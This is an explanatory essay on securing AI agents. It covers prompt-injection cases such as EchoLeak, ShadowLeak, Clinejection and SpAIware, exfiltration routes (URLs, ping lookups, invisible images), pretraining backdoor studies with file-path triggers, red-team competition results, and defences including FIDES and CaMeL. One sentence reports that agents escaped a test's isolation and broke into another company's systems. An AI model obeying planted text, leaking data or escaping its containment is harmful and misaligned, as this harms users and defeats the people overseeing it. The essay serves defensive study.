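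An attack can persist in an agent's notes after the task that introduced it has ended. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent that fetches a supplier's invoice on Monday and stores its details, including a bank account number that belongs to the attacker. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed on Monday, and the money goes to the attacker, although the agent has read nothing from outside that day. The attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction, because the agent does what the user asked but uses the wrong account number. On the sealed network, the planted paragraph might get the agent to store a note that one website's reports are reliable and need no checking, and that note would remain even if someone deleted the report the next day.

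None of this requires a reply to the attacker. The attack probably also requires less knowledge of the isolated network than Stuxnet did, because the attacker can give an agent a general aim, such as correcting every file that contradicts the imported report, and leave it to find the files and the right tool. The attacker still doesn't know whether the agency uses an agent at all, and a vague instruction may well do nothing.

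The diode does prevent theft. A malicious paragraph in the imported data could order the agent to collect secret documents and post them to a website, and the agent might try, but the request would not leave the network. Nor can the attacker receive a list of the agent's tools or an error message. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their wording, and he suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of this. Behind a diode, they can't refine it against the real agent, but they may be able to practise on their own copy if the agency uses a model that anyone can download.

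This protection against theft ends if the network exports anything the agent has handled. An agent that drafts unclassified reports could follow an imported instruction to encode secrets in its choice of words, much as the implant did by varying date formats.

David C's post also contains a rule that would limit the damage inside. The rule, which comes from an exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is very close to Biba's low-water-mark policy. An agent that had read the Monday reports would have only the rights that the agency gives to strangers on the Internet. It could write a summary for a person to read, but it could not edit the folder, send mail or save notes. It could still write the false summary, and it could lose rights it needs halfway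 through a job, a problem Biba complained about.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI sells something similar to the sealed agent. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 13 February 2026) announced an optional setting meant to stop prompt injection from carrying private data out of a conversation. The setting is for people who face a high risk of attack, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI first offered it only to organisations with certain ChatGPT plans and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

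Ordinary web browsing can send data out, because ChatGPT has to send a page's address to a server to open the page. Planted text could lead ChatGPT to add a customer's name or a password to an address on the attacker's site and open it. The attacker would then find the secret in the server's records.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only cached pages, which are stored copies, so no live requests leave the network that OpenAI controls. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists further restrictions:

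- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out longer tasks, are off.
- Users cannot allow code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, to connect to the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, although users can still upload their own.

OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic. The software around the model enforces them, so they hold even if planted text fully controls the model's output.

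The arrangement is close to an inward diode, since web pages reach the model through the cache and very little can go back. It leaves a similar integrity gap. According to the help page, the setting "does not prevent prompt injections from appearing in the content ChatGPT processes," so an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file could still affect how ChatGPT behaves or make its answer wrong. The setting also leaves ChatGPT's memory feature unchanged, so it offers no specific protection against a planted note that misleads a later conversation.

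It is also a weaker barrier to outgoing data than a missing fibre. A user can switch it off for a single chat, and it has no effect on the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workspaces that an organisation manages, it does not automatically turn off connected apps, so the administrator has to decide which ones are safe. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything that a malicious outsider could see, because even a comment in a shared document could carry a secret to anyone able to open it. OpenAI also says that data could still get out through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

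Willison (2026) wrote that the setting "looks really good to me." That seems a fair judgement of its purpose. Someone who keeps client files in ChatGPT mostly fears a leak and can check an odd answer. The setting does much less for someone who acts on answers without checking them.

### The model is an import too

An agency whose network sends nothing out can't use a model in a vendor's data centre, so it has to import the model itself. The model is a file of billions of numbers, called parameters, that the developer set by training on huge amounts of text. Much of that text usually comes from the public web, where anyone can write, so the import contains traces of many untrusted documents even if the agency never imports those documents directly.

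The usual checks reveal little about a model file, because it can have the right size and format whatever numbers it contains. A signature shows which company released the model, but the company may not know what the model learned from its training data. The particular worry is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers were mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the average length in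 the study.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their standard runs used 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, aiming to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

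They then gave each model 300 genuine passages, with and without the phrase, and measured the perplexity of its continuations, which is high when text is improbable. If the phrase raises perplexity by 50, the text is already visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, while 100 documents never worked reliably. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The number needed hardly changed as the models and their training data grew, so the required share shrank.

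One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, but Anthropic argues in its account of the study that writing them is not the main obstacle. The attacker also has to get the pages into the data a developer uses, and the developer can then inspect that data, which gives the defence some advantage.

Producing gibberish is also far short of sabotage. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours while models were learning from general text. Besides gibberish, they made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Commercial models are also far larger than the largest model they tested, which had 13 billion parameters.

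Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more realistic attack. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poisoned documents making up 0.1%, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website, so the attacker could change what the script did at any time. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in an ordinary request from a user.

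The backdoor survived. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt. With the 4-billion-parameter agent, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare characters, compared with 13.1% and 2.1% for the smallest agent. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did about as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability, so an agency that tested such a model before accepting it would probably not notice the backdoor.

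The poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical prose, not an attack on an AI system. One example was a programmer's note mentioning that files at a certain path now set off the command. The rest of the poison was mock conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. With the file path as the trigger, the prose had a success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the conversations.

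But these high rates required 0.1% poison, which was about 500,000 documents by the study's figures. With 2,500 documents, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare characters, again within 32 attempts, and that figure comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test smaller amounts with the file path. The two studies together do not show that 250 documents can make an agent run an attacker's commands.

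Later training can also remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted one during fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training, so that a certain phrase made a model comply with harmful requests. Clean training on people's preferences then disabled the backdoor. The same kind of training had almost no effect on the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents. One likely reason is that preference training for harmlessness directly discourages complying with harmful requests but doesn't address a file path and a download command. The backdoors also entered at different stages, which might matter as much.

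Hu and colleagues' command would fail behind an inward diode, as the SolarWinds back door's request would, because downloading a script means contacting the attacker's server. A fixed command that deletes files would still run. Hu and colleagues did not try one, but they believe their method could in principle plant any fixed command. The attacker could send the rare characters that trigger it through the diode in a public report the agency wanted to read. The poisoned model and its trigger would then both have arrived by the permitted route, perhaps years apart.

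Because inspecting the model may not reveal a backdoor, Hu and colleagues suggest limiting what the agent can do, for example by running it with minimal permissions, allowing only listed commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones.

### Sending plant data out to the model

An industrial plant can reverse the arrangement by keeping the model outside its network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, encourages designs that push data out of the plant's network to an AI system without giving that system persistent access back in. A diode that only lets data out would block that access in hardware.

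Smaller predictive models, trained on sensor readings, often already run inside plants. Language models typically work on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the plant, and CISA wants to keep them away from anything critical. It lists prompt injection and plausible falsehoods among their risks, and says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also says AI of any kind should have little active control over equipment without a person in the loop, and that the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI fails.

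CISA gives a fictional example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. If somebody corrupts the model, or it is wrong, the operators might replace a healthy generator or keep running a failing one. Because the link only carries data outward, the mistake has to pass through a person, who can first check the generator's vibration or listen to it. CISA worries that people will lose this skill if they rely on the AI for long enough.

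The plant gives up some confidentiality for this protection. Network diagrams and descriptions of how the safety systems work stay useful to an attacker for years. Voltage and pressure readings go out of date quickly, but they can reveal what a site is doing, and a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form long after the plant would have discarded the originals. CISA advises operators to ask how vendors use the data and not to share sensitive data with externally hosted models.

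Some operators will want the model's advice to return automatically, for instance to adjust a process every few minutes. Ginter's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, written for a company that sells one-way gateways, describes a way to limit what comes back. If a cloud-based AI writes commands straight to the controllers, it could send a command for 352 °C, and a firewall would have little chance of determining whether that was safe. If the AI can send only a percentage of the permitted temperature range, such as 73%, a simple format check is enough. A corrupted model could still set a wasteful temperature, but not one outside the range set by the plant's engineers.

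## Is untrusted input a larger risk to AI agents than leaked secrets?

Behind an inward diode, an agent that follows a planted instruction can damage the network but can't send anything out, so untrusted input is clearly the larger risk there. Most agents can send data out, and for them the two risks are hard to compare because untrusted input is a cause and a leaked secret is a harm. A planted instruction may make an agent leak a secret, or change something without leaking anything. An agent may also leak a secret with no attacker involved. It helps to ask separately whether hostile text causes most of the harm, and whether the harm is mostly leaks or mostly unauthorised changes.

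### Hostile text that ended in a leak

EchoLeak is probably the best-known case. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and documents. In 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it give some of that material away. The attack had three steps, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026):

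1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions to someone in the organisation.
2. Copilot retrieves the email while preparing an answer and follows the instructions.
3. Copilot gathers data from beyond that email and encodes it in an outgoing request that the attacker can observe.

The flaw could be exploited without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known use of it against customers.

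An earlier attack on the same product did need a click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found, in invisible characters, into a link. Clicking the link sent the data out. Amazon fixed a similar problem in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links. This blocked one way for data to leave but did not stop planted text from steering the assistant.

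A third company's product, OpenAI's ChatGPT, had the same weakness in its Deep Research feature. In an attack called ShadowLeak, the attacker hid instructions in an email for Deep Research to find sensitive messages in the user's Gmail account and put them in a web address that it then visited. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own network might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the attack on real victims.

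Blocking each route by which data can leave an agent is difficult. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for a person's approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running ping, which checks whether another computer responds. Ping first looks up the other computer's address, which sends a request over the network. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains how instructions in a code file could make the agent read a secret key and include it in the name to look up. The SolarWinds back door hid its victims' names in the same kind of request.

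The same paper checks eleven real attacks on agents against five security principles. Control over where information flows failed in all eleven, and excessive permissions contributed to six. This is decent evidence that researchers' attacks on agents usually result in leaks. It is weaker evidence about what criminals do, because the eleven attacks are a selection, and a stolen password makes a more convincing demonstration than a subtly wrong document.

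One of the eleven, known as SpAIware, also changed stored data. A hostile web page or document got the ChatGPT app for Mac to save instructions in its memory feature. From then on, the app sent every conversation to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the user's words. Blocking this outgoing data would have stopped the theft but left the attacker's instructions in memory.

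### A planted title and a tampered release

In February 2026, an attack on the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, ended with tampered software on users' computers. The developers used another agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports that strangers posted on the project's page. Each report's title went into this agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

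Adnan Khan, a security researcher, published the flaw on 9 February under the name Clinejection. He showed that an instruction in a title could make the agent install a package the attacker controlled. Code in the package could then plant files in a cache shared with the project's release system, which held the keys for publishing new versions.

Eight days later, somebody used a stolen key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline's developers withdrew it. The link between a planted title and the stolen key rests largely on the account of Khan, who believes that somebody found his test of the attack and used it against Cline.

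The intruder added a legitimate program, but could have added one that erased disks. The harm to Cline's users was a loss of integrity, but the publishing key had to leak first. Blocking outgoing data might therefore have stopped this attack. It would not necessarily have stopped a variant in which the planted files altered the software inside the release system, because the developers would then have published the tampered version themselves.

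### What people plant on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", across 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and results from two search engines for Internet-connected devices. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles.

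Only 13 of them were meant to steal information, and nine of those asked only for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt any AI system that read the page, mostly by making it produce garbage such as random numbers. A few of these were more harmful, including commands to delete a database. Another 1,521 were meant to improve someone's reputation, for example by demanding a positive review or recommending a job candidate.

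Many of the rest were defensive. Site owners wrote about 4,100 to keep AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. In Biba's terms even these are breaches of integrity, because an outsider is trying to direct somebody else's software, though it is hard to object when a site owner is turning away a scraper.

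These counts suggest that people who plant text on public pages mostly want to change what an AI system does, not steal its secrets. But a thief has little reason to use a public page, since an email to the right person is more likely to reach an agent that holds something worth stealing. A search for known phrases also misses anyone who words an instruction differently. The study therefore provides much more evidence about nuisance instructions than about attempts to steal secrets.

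Khodayari and colleagues found that models rarely followed instructions planted in web pages. They ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise such pages. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which shows a model that some text is a comment or a heading, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. An import pipeline that reduces web pages to plain text may therefore make an agent somewhat easier to steer, while protecting the computer from malformed files.

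### Paying people to attack agents

Competitions measure what determined attackers can do. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 leading models. The agents worked in 44 simulated jobs, each with rules for the agent and a goal for the attacker. In one, the agent was a medical clerk and the attacker tried to get another patient's records.

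Participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Some typed attacks to the agent as its user, while others hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a command in a log entry to change file permissions across a whole system. The organisers published success rates broken down by attack route and type of harm.

| Goal of the attack | Typed by the user | Hidden in outside material |
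|---|---|---|
| Leak private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Take a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produce forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| All goals, including harmful objectives | 5.7% | 27.1% |

(These rates are successes per session, and a session could contain many attempts, which is probably why they are far above the 3.4% that the totals imply.)

Instructions hidden in what an agent read worked nearly five times as often as instructions typed to it directly. They worked almost nine times as often for forbidden actions and almost four times as often for leaks. This supports the view that what an agent reads is its weak point. However, the hidden and typed tests used different jobs and goals, so some of the gap may come from easier scenarios.

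With hidden instructions, forbidden actions succeeded about 1.2 times as often as leaks. If an agent's owner expects equal numbers of both kinds of attempt, forbidden actions are the greater risk unless a typical leak would do at least 1.2 times as much harm as a typical forbidden action. Because the rates are so close, the answer for most owners will depend on what information the agent holds and what it can change.

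A later competition was harder for attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, all through hidden instructions. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Every model failed against some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

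The drop from 27.1% to 3.2% is not evidence of progress, because the later figure counts individual attempts and required concealment. The rates also don't predict how often attacks would succeed in a real office. Attackers saw the agent's whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers rarely do. The organisers also switched off the extra filters that some vendors put around their models.

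Some of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios show how much harm is possible without a leak, though they did not divide their results between leaks and actions. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A marketing message contains instructions to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a friendly, plausible summary and misses the deadline. No secret leaked, and a diode would not have prevented this.

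The competition also tested whether attacks developed on one model work on another. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, a model anyone can download, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An agency that puts a strong model behind a diode therefore gets some protection from attackers who can practise only on weaker models, but less from those who can practise on the same model or a stronger one.

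Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The scenarios now cover stealing private data, destroying data, taking over systems and making unintended payments. The last three are mainly attacks on integrity.

### What other tests add

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that do long technical jobs by typing commands. They planted instructions in files, file names and program output that an agent would come across. Of their 56 attacks, 11 were meant to steal data and 45 had other goals, such as corrupting a code repository, creating an administrator account or introducing unverified software.

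Across 26,220 undefended runs with 19 models, an average of 19.6% ended with the agent following the planted instruction. GPT-5 did so in 26.3% of its runs, and it also finished the user's task in 94.3% of them. It often treated the planted instruction as a required step in the task. A user who only checks whether the task was finished would probably not notice the attack.

The software around the model strongly affects these rates. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks inside two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions in a group chat succeeded against every model tested, while instructions in emails succeeded 2% to 20% of the time. The agent's software probably handled chat messages more like requests from its user.

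Newer models may resist prompt injection better. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against it one-sixth as often as a model it released four months earlier. The figure is OpenAI's own, and a lower failure rate helps less against an attacker who can keep trying.

### Leaks with no hostile document

The evidence suggests that agents can leak secrets even when they read only trusted material. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which agents disclosed too much during routine tasks. One of these, PrivacyLens, found that instructions to protect privacy reduced inappropriate disclosure but did not end it, even with leading models. Another, SPILLAGE, found that agents disclose facts through clicks and page visits as well as through what they write.

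Suppose an assistant has to move a client meeting because its user has a hospital appointment. It might tell the client about the hospital because the appointment was in the calendar and seemed to explain the change. No attacker was involved, so checking incoming text would not have prevented the leak.

Shim and colleagues then tried to extract secrets without planted commands or hacked tools. In one attack, the outsider creates a shared work page and leaves a section for the agent to fill in. The agent does not recognise this as a request for information and writes down what it knows. In another, the outsider mixes real and invented records and asks the agent to clean up the list. The agent refuses to delete the real records, so the outsider learns which ones are real.

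These attacks extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items from agents whose prompts contained a strict procedure for checking consent. Earlier attacks had extracted at most 3% from agents with the same procedure. The outsider's messages are still untrusted input, so an attacker was involved, but the messages contained no planted command to detect. The owner also couldn't simply block the agent from communicating with outsiders, because dealing with them was its job.

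Agents can also take unauthorised actions without reading anything hostile. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolation of an internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Case | Hostile text read | Secrets leaked | Unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes | No |
| ShadowLeak | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Code and ping | Yes | Yes | No |
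| SpAIware | Yes | Yes | Yes, to ChatGPT's memory |
| Cline release | Yes, by Khan's account | Yes, the publishing key | Yes, to users' software |
| Oversharing in routine tasks | No | Yes | No |

Hostile text caused most of these cases, but every case included a leak and only two included an unauthorised change. The recorded cases therefore support the claim that untrusted input is the main way attackers get in, but not the claim that leaks matter less.

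### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules of thumb deal with this problem, and they treat leaks and changes differently. In June 2025 Simon Willison, the developer who later praised Lockdown Mode, described a "lethal trifecta" of abilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

If an agent reads untrusted input, has access to private data and can send data out, an attacker's instruction can make it find the private data and send it to the attacker. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both involved all three conditions. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, so an owner who stops the agent from sending data out can let it read anything. An inward diode works the same way, letting data in but not out.

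Willison's rule is about stealing data, and it does not cover an agent that deletes files. In October 2025 Meta published the *Agents Rule of Two*, which builds on his idea and on a rule that Google's Chrome developers use for risky code. Within one session, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
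- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions. Meta's last property covers both sending data out and changing things, so blocking outbound data is not enough if the agent can still edit records. Removing untrustworthy input satisfies either rule.

| Agent | All of the trifecta? | Within the Rule of Two? | What can still go wrong |
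|---|---|---|---|
| Reads private mail, browses the web and sends messages | Yes | No | Theft and unauthorised changes |
| Reads imported reports and edits files on a sealed network | No | No | Corrupted files |
| Reads imported reports and only writes summaries on a sealed network | No | Yes | False summaries |
| Browses and posts on the web, with no private data | No | Yes | False answers and harmful posts |
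| Reads only trusted files and sends messages | No | Yes | Oversharing and the agent's own mistakes |

The second row shows the sealed agent from earlier, which passes Willison's test but fails Meta's, so Meta's test is better for an isolated network.

Meta's rule also has gaps. Willison objected that an agent without access to anything sensitive can still do harm if it reads untrustworthy input and can change things. Meta had labeled that combination safe in a diagram and changed the label to "lower risk". The rule also applies only within a single session. The invoice attack that Girrens and Wang describe is spread over two days, and if the owner treats each day as a separate session and trusts the agent's notes, each session might comply with the rule. Human approval works only if the person sees what the agent is really about to do, and most of the successful attacks in the 2026 competition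 hid this.

### Which agents the claim fits

For an agent on a network with no exports, untrusted input is almost by definition a larger risk than leaked secrets, since nothing can leak. An owner who has bought a data diode for such a network should next spend money on limiting what the agent may change.

Untrusted input is also the larger risk for agents whose actions can do harm directly, such as those that publish software, make payments or run equipment. An attacker who gets a malicious release onto 4,000 computers does not need to get any information back. A leaked secret can still matter for these agents, as the Cline key did, mainly because it lets the attacker make changes.

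Leaked secrets are the larger risk for an assistant that reads confidential mail and can do little except answer questions. The user can often check a bad answer, but a stolen customer list can't be made secret again. An export block is probably the most valuable single control for such an assistant, because it removes much of the harm from EchoLeak-style attacks even if the model obeys every planted instruction it reads. If the assistant has to write to outsiders, the owner can't block all exports and has to control what goes into each message, including messages that no attacker influenced.

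Many coding agents face both risks. They hold passwords and keys, read text from strangers and produce software that other people run. Blocking outbound connections protects the keys but also stops the agent from fetching the packages it needs, so owners tend to leave at least some connections open. Ranking the two risks is not much use for these agents, because an attacker can use a stolen key to tamper with the software and use tampered software to steal more keys.

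## Can an AI agent be held to both rules at once?

A coding agent that holds keys and publishes software needs both the secrecy rule and the trust rule. Information-flow control labels data by secrecy and trust, and uses those labels to decide where the data may go. In an agent, the software around the model labels everything the model reads and checks the labels before each tool call. In tests, this has stopped planted instructions from controlling an agent's actions, but it has also stopped agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. It does little to prevent false answers.

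### Two labels on one email

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. Its central part, the planner, asks the model what to do next and passes on the tool calls the model requests. A policy check sits between the planner and the tools. The check is ordinary software that applies fixed rules to the labels, so rewording an instruction doesn't help an attacker.

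Trust has two levels, trusted and untrusted. For secrecy, FIDES can use a list of the people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Cal may read one document and Bob, Cal and Di may read another, only Bob and Cal may read a summary of both.

Nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's context, the text it has in front of it, produced a given output. The software therefore gives the whole context one combined label, and updates it whenever something new comes in:

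- new readers(context) = the people on both readers(context) and readers(item)
- new trust(context) = the lower of trust(context) and trust(item)

The trust line is Biba's low-water-mark rule, applied to a conversation instead of a program.

Suppose Maya tells her assistant to read Omar's latest email about Friday's dinner, put the time in her calendar and tell the restaurant how many people are coming. With labels and checks but none of FIDES's other features, the task goes like this:

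1. The context holds the developer's instructions and Maya's request. The software treats both as trusted and public.
2. The model asks to read the email. Reading changes nothing and sends nothing to an outsider, so the software allows it.
3. The email arrives with the label "untrusted, readable by Maya and Omar". The context takes on both parts of the label.
4. The model asks to add a calendar entry. A call that changes data needs a trusted context, so the software refuses.
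5. The model asks to message the restaurant. The restaurant is not on the list of readers, so the software refuses again.

The software never examines what Omar's email says. This makes the protection strong, but it also means Maya gets nothing done, even if the email is honest.

The agent could still reply to Omar, because he is allowed to read everything in the context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, spells out the policy. A tool that changes something needs a trusted context, while a tool that sends data out needs either a trusted context or recipients who are all allowed to read the data.

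### What the secrecy check misses

Suppose the software runs only the secrecy check, and somebody has broken into Omar's account. His email contains an instruction to delete every meeting in Maya's calendar. Deleting meetings sends no data to anyone, so the call passes. The attacker can't get the calendar posted on a website but can wipe it, like an attacker outside a diode that only lets data in. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their secrecy policy alone does not prevent prompt injection and only limits its effect, by blocking flows to people who shouldn't have the data.

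Running only the trust check leaves a different gap, because an agent that has read only trusted files could send any of them to anybody. Costa and colleagues relate this to robust declassification, since no outsider can steer the release, and say that such releases can be assumed intentional. That assumption seems too strong for a language model. The assistant that mentions its user's hospital appointment to a client has read nothing hostile, and nobody intended the disclosure. Costa and colleagues note elsewhere that models also make harmful mistakes on trusted data. Requiring both a trusted context and permitted readers for every outgoing message would close this gap but lead to more refusals.

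Even with both checks, the secrecy guarantee is weaker than a diode's. It covers data that the agent puts into a call, but not what an observer can infer from timing or from which tools the agent uses and in what order. Costa and colleagues considered requiring noninterference, the property that the diode's short proof establishes, but rejected it because the agent could then make almost no publicly visible calls after reading anything secret.

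### Acting on an email without reading it

Maya's task failed because the planner's model read the email. When text would change the context's label, FIDES avoids this by storing the text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents when it calls the tool. If Maya asks for her three latest emails to go to a colleague, the planner can arrange it without reading them, so nothing in them can change the recipient.

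Some tasks require a model to read the text. FIDES uses a second model for this, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. This quarantined model has no tools, and its answers go into new hidden variables that keep the labels of whatever it read.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the content of the text. The planner can then query the quarantined model for an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, and read only that answer. The software forces the output into that form. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, which is too small to hold an instruction, so a policy may endorse it, meaning accept it even though it comes from an untrusted source.

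With these additions, Maya's task can go through:

1. The planner fetches the email. The text goes into a hidden variable, and the context stays trusted and public.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the email gives a time for the dinner, and opens the answer, which is yes.
3. The quarantined model extracts the time and the number of guests in a fixed format. Both stay hidden.
4. The planner calls the calendar tool with the hidden time. The policy allows this if it accepts the one bit.
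5. The planner sends the hidden number to the restaurant. The number still carries the label "readable by Maya and Omar", so a strict secrecy check would refuse. Under the policy that Kolluri and colleagues describe, the message goes out, because the decision to send it came from Maya's request.

Whoever wrote the email still chooses the time and the number, so a false email can put a wrong time in Maya's calendar, though it can't make the assistant delete anything. An attacker who controls twenty yes-or-no answers can also choose among more than a million paths, although each path contains only calls that the planner was prepared to make.

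CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is stricter about the plan. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into a complete program before any tool runs, and an interpreter then carries it out. A quarantined model reads what the tools return but cannot alter the program, and the model that wrote the program never sees those results. Maya's program would fetch the email, extract two values, add a calendar entry and send a message, and nothing Omar writes could add a fifth step.

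A fixed plan can still carry poisoned values, such as a thief's account number in a payment. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy about those tags. A payment tool's policy could require that the account number come from the user's own address book. These policies can be more precise than rules based on two labels, but Girrens and Wang point out that the protection then depends on every tool's policy being correct.

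The two designs differ most on a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". CaMeL's plan can't depend on the list's contents. FIDES lets the planner read the list, but doing so makes the context untrusted, so the planner is no longer allowed to do most of the tasks.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually compare these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It hides instructions in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and an attack whose author knows which tools the agent has.

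Against an agent with no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES's hidden variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following the instructions in it. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three, which they discounted after reviewing the runs by hand. Some of the cases they discounted in this review were attacks that changed only the text an agent produced. They also labelled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks use, and the owner of an agent in real use has no such list.

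The share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking shows the price:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise FIDES's 8-point gain over the agent that has only labels and checks. An owner deciding whether to adopt FIDES would probably care more about its 34-point drop relative to the agent with no defence.

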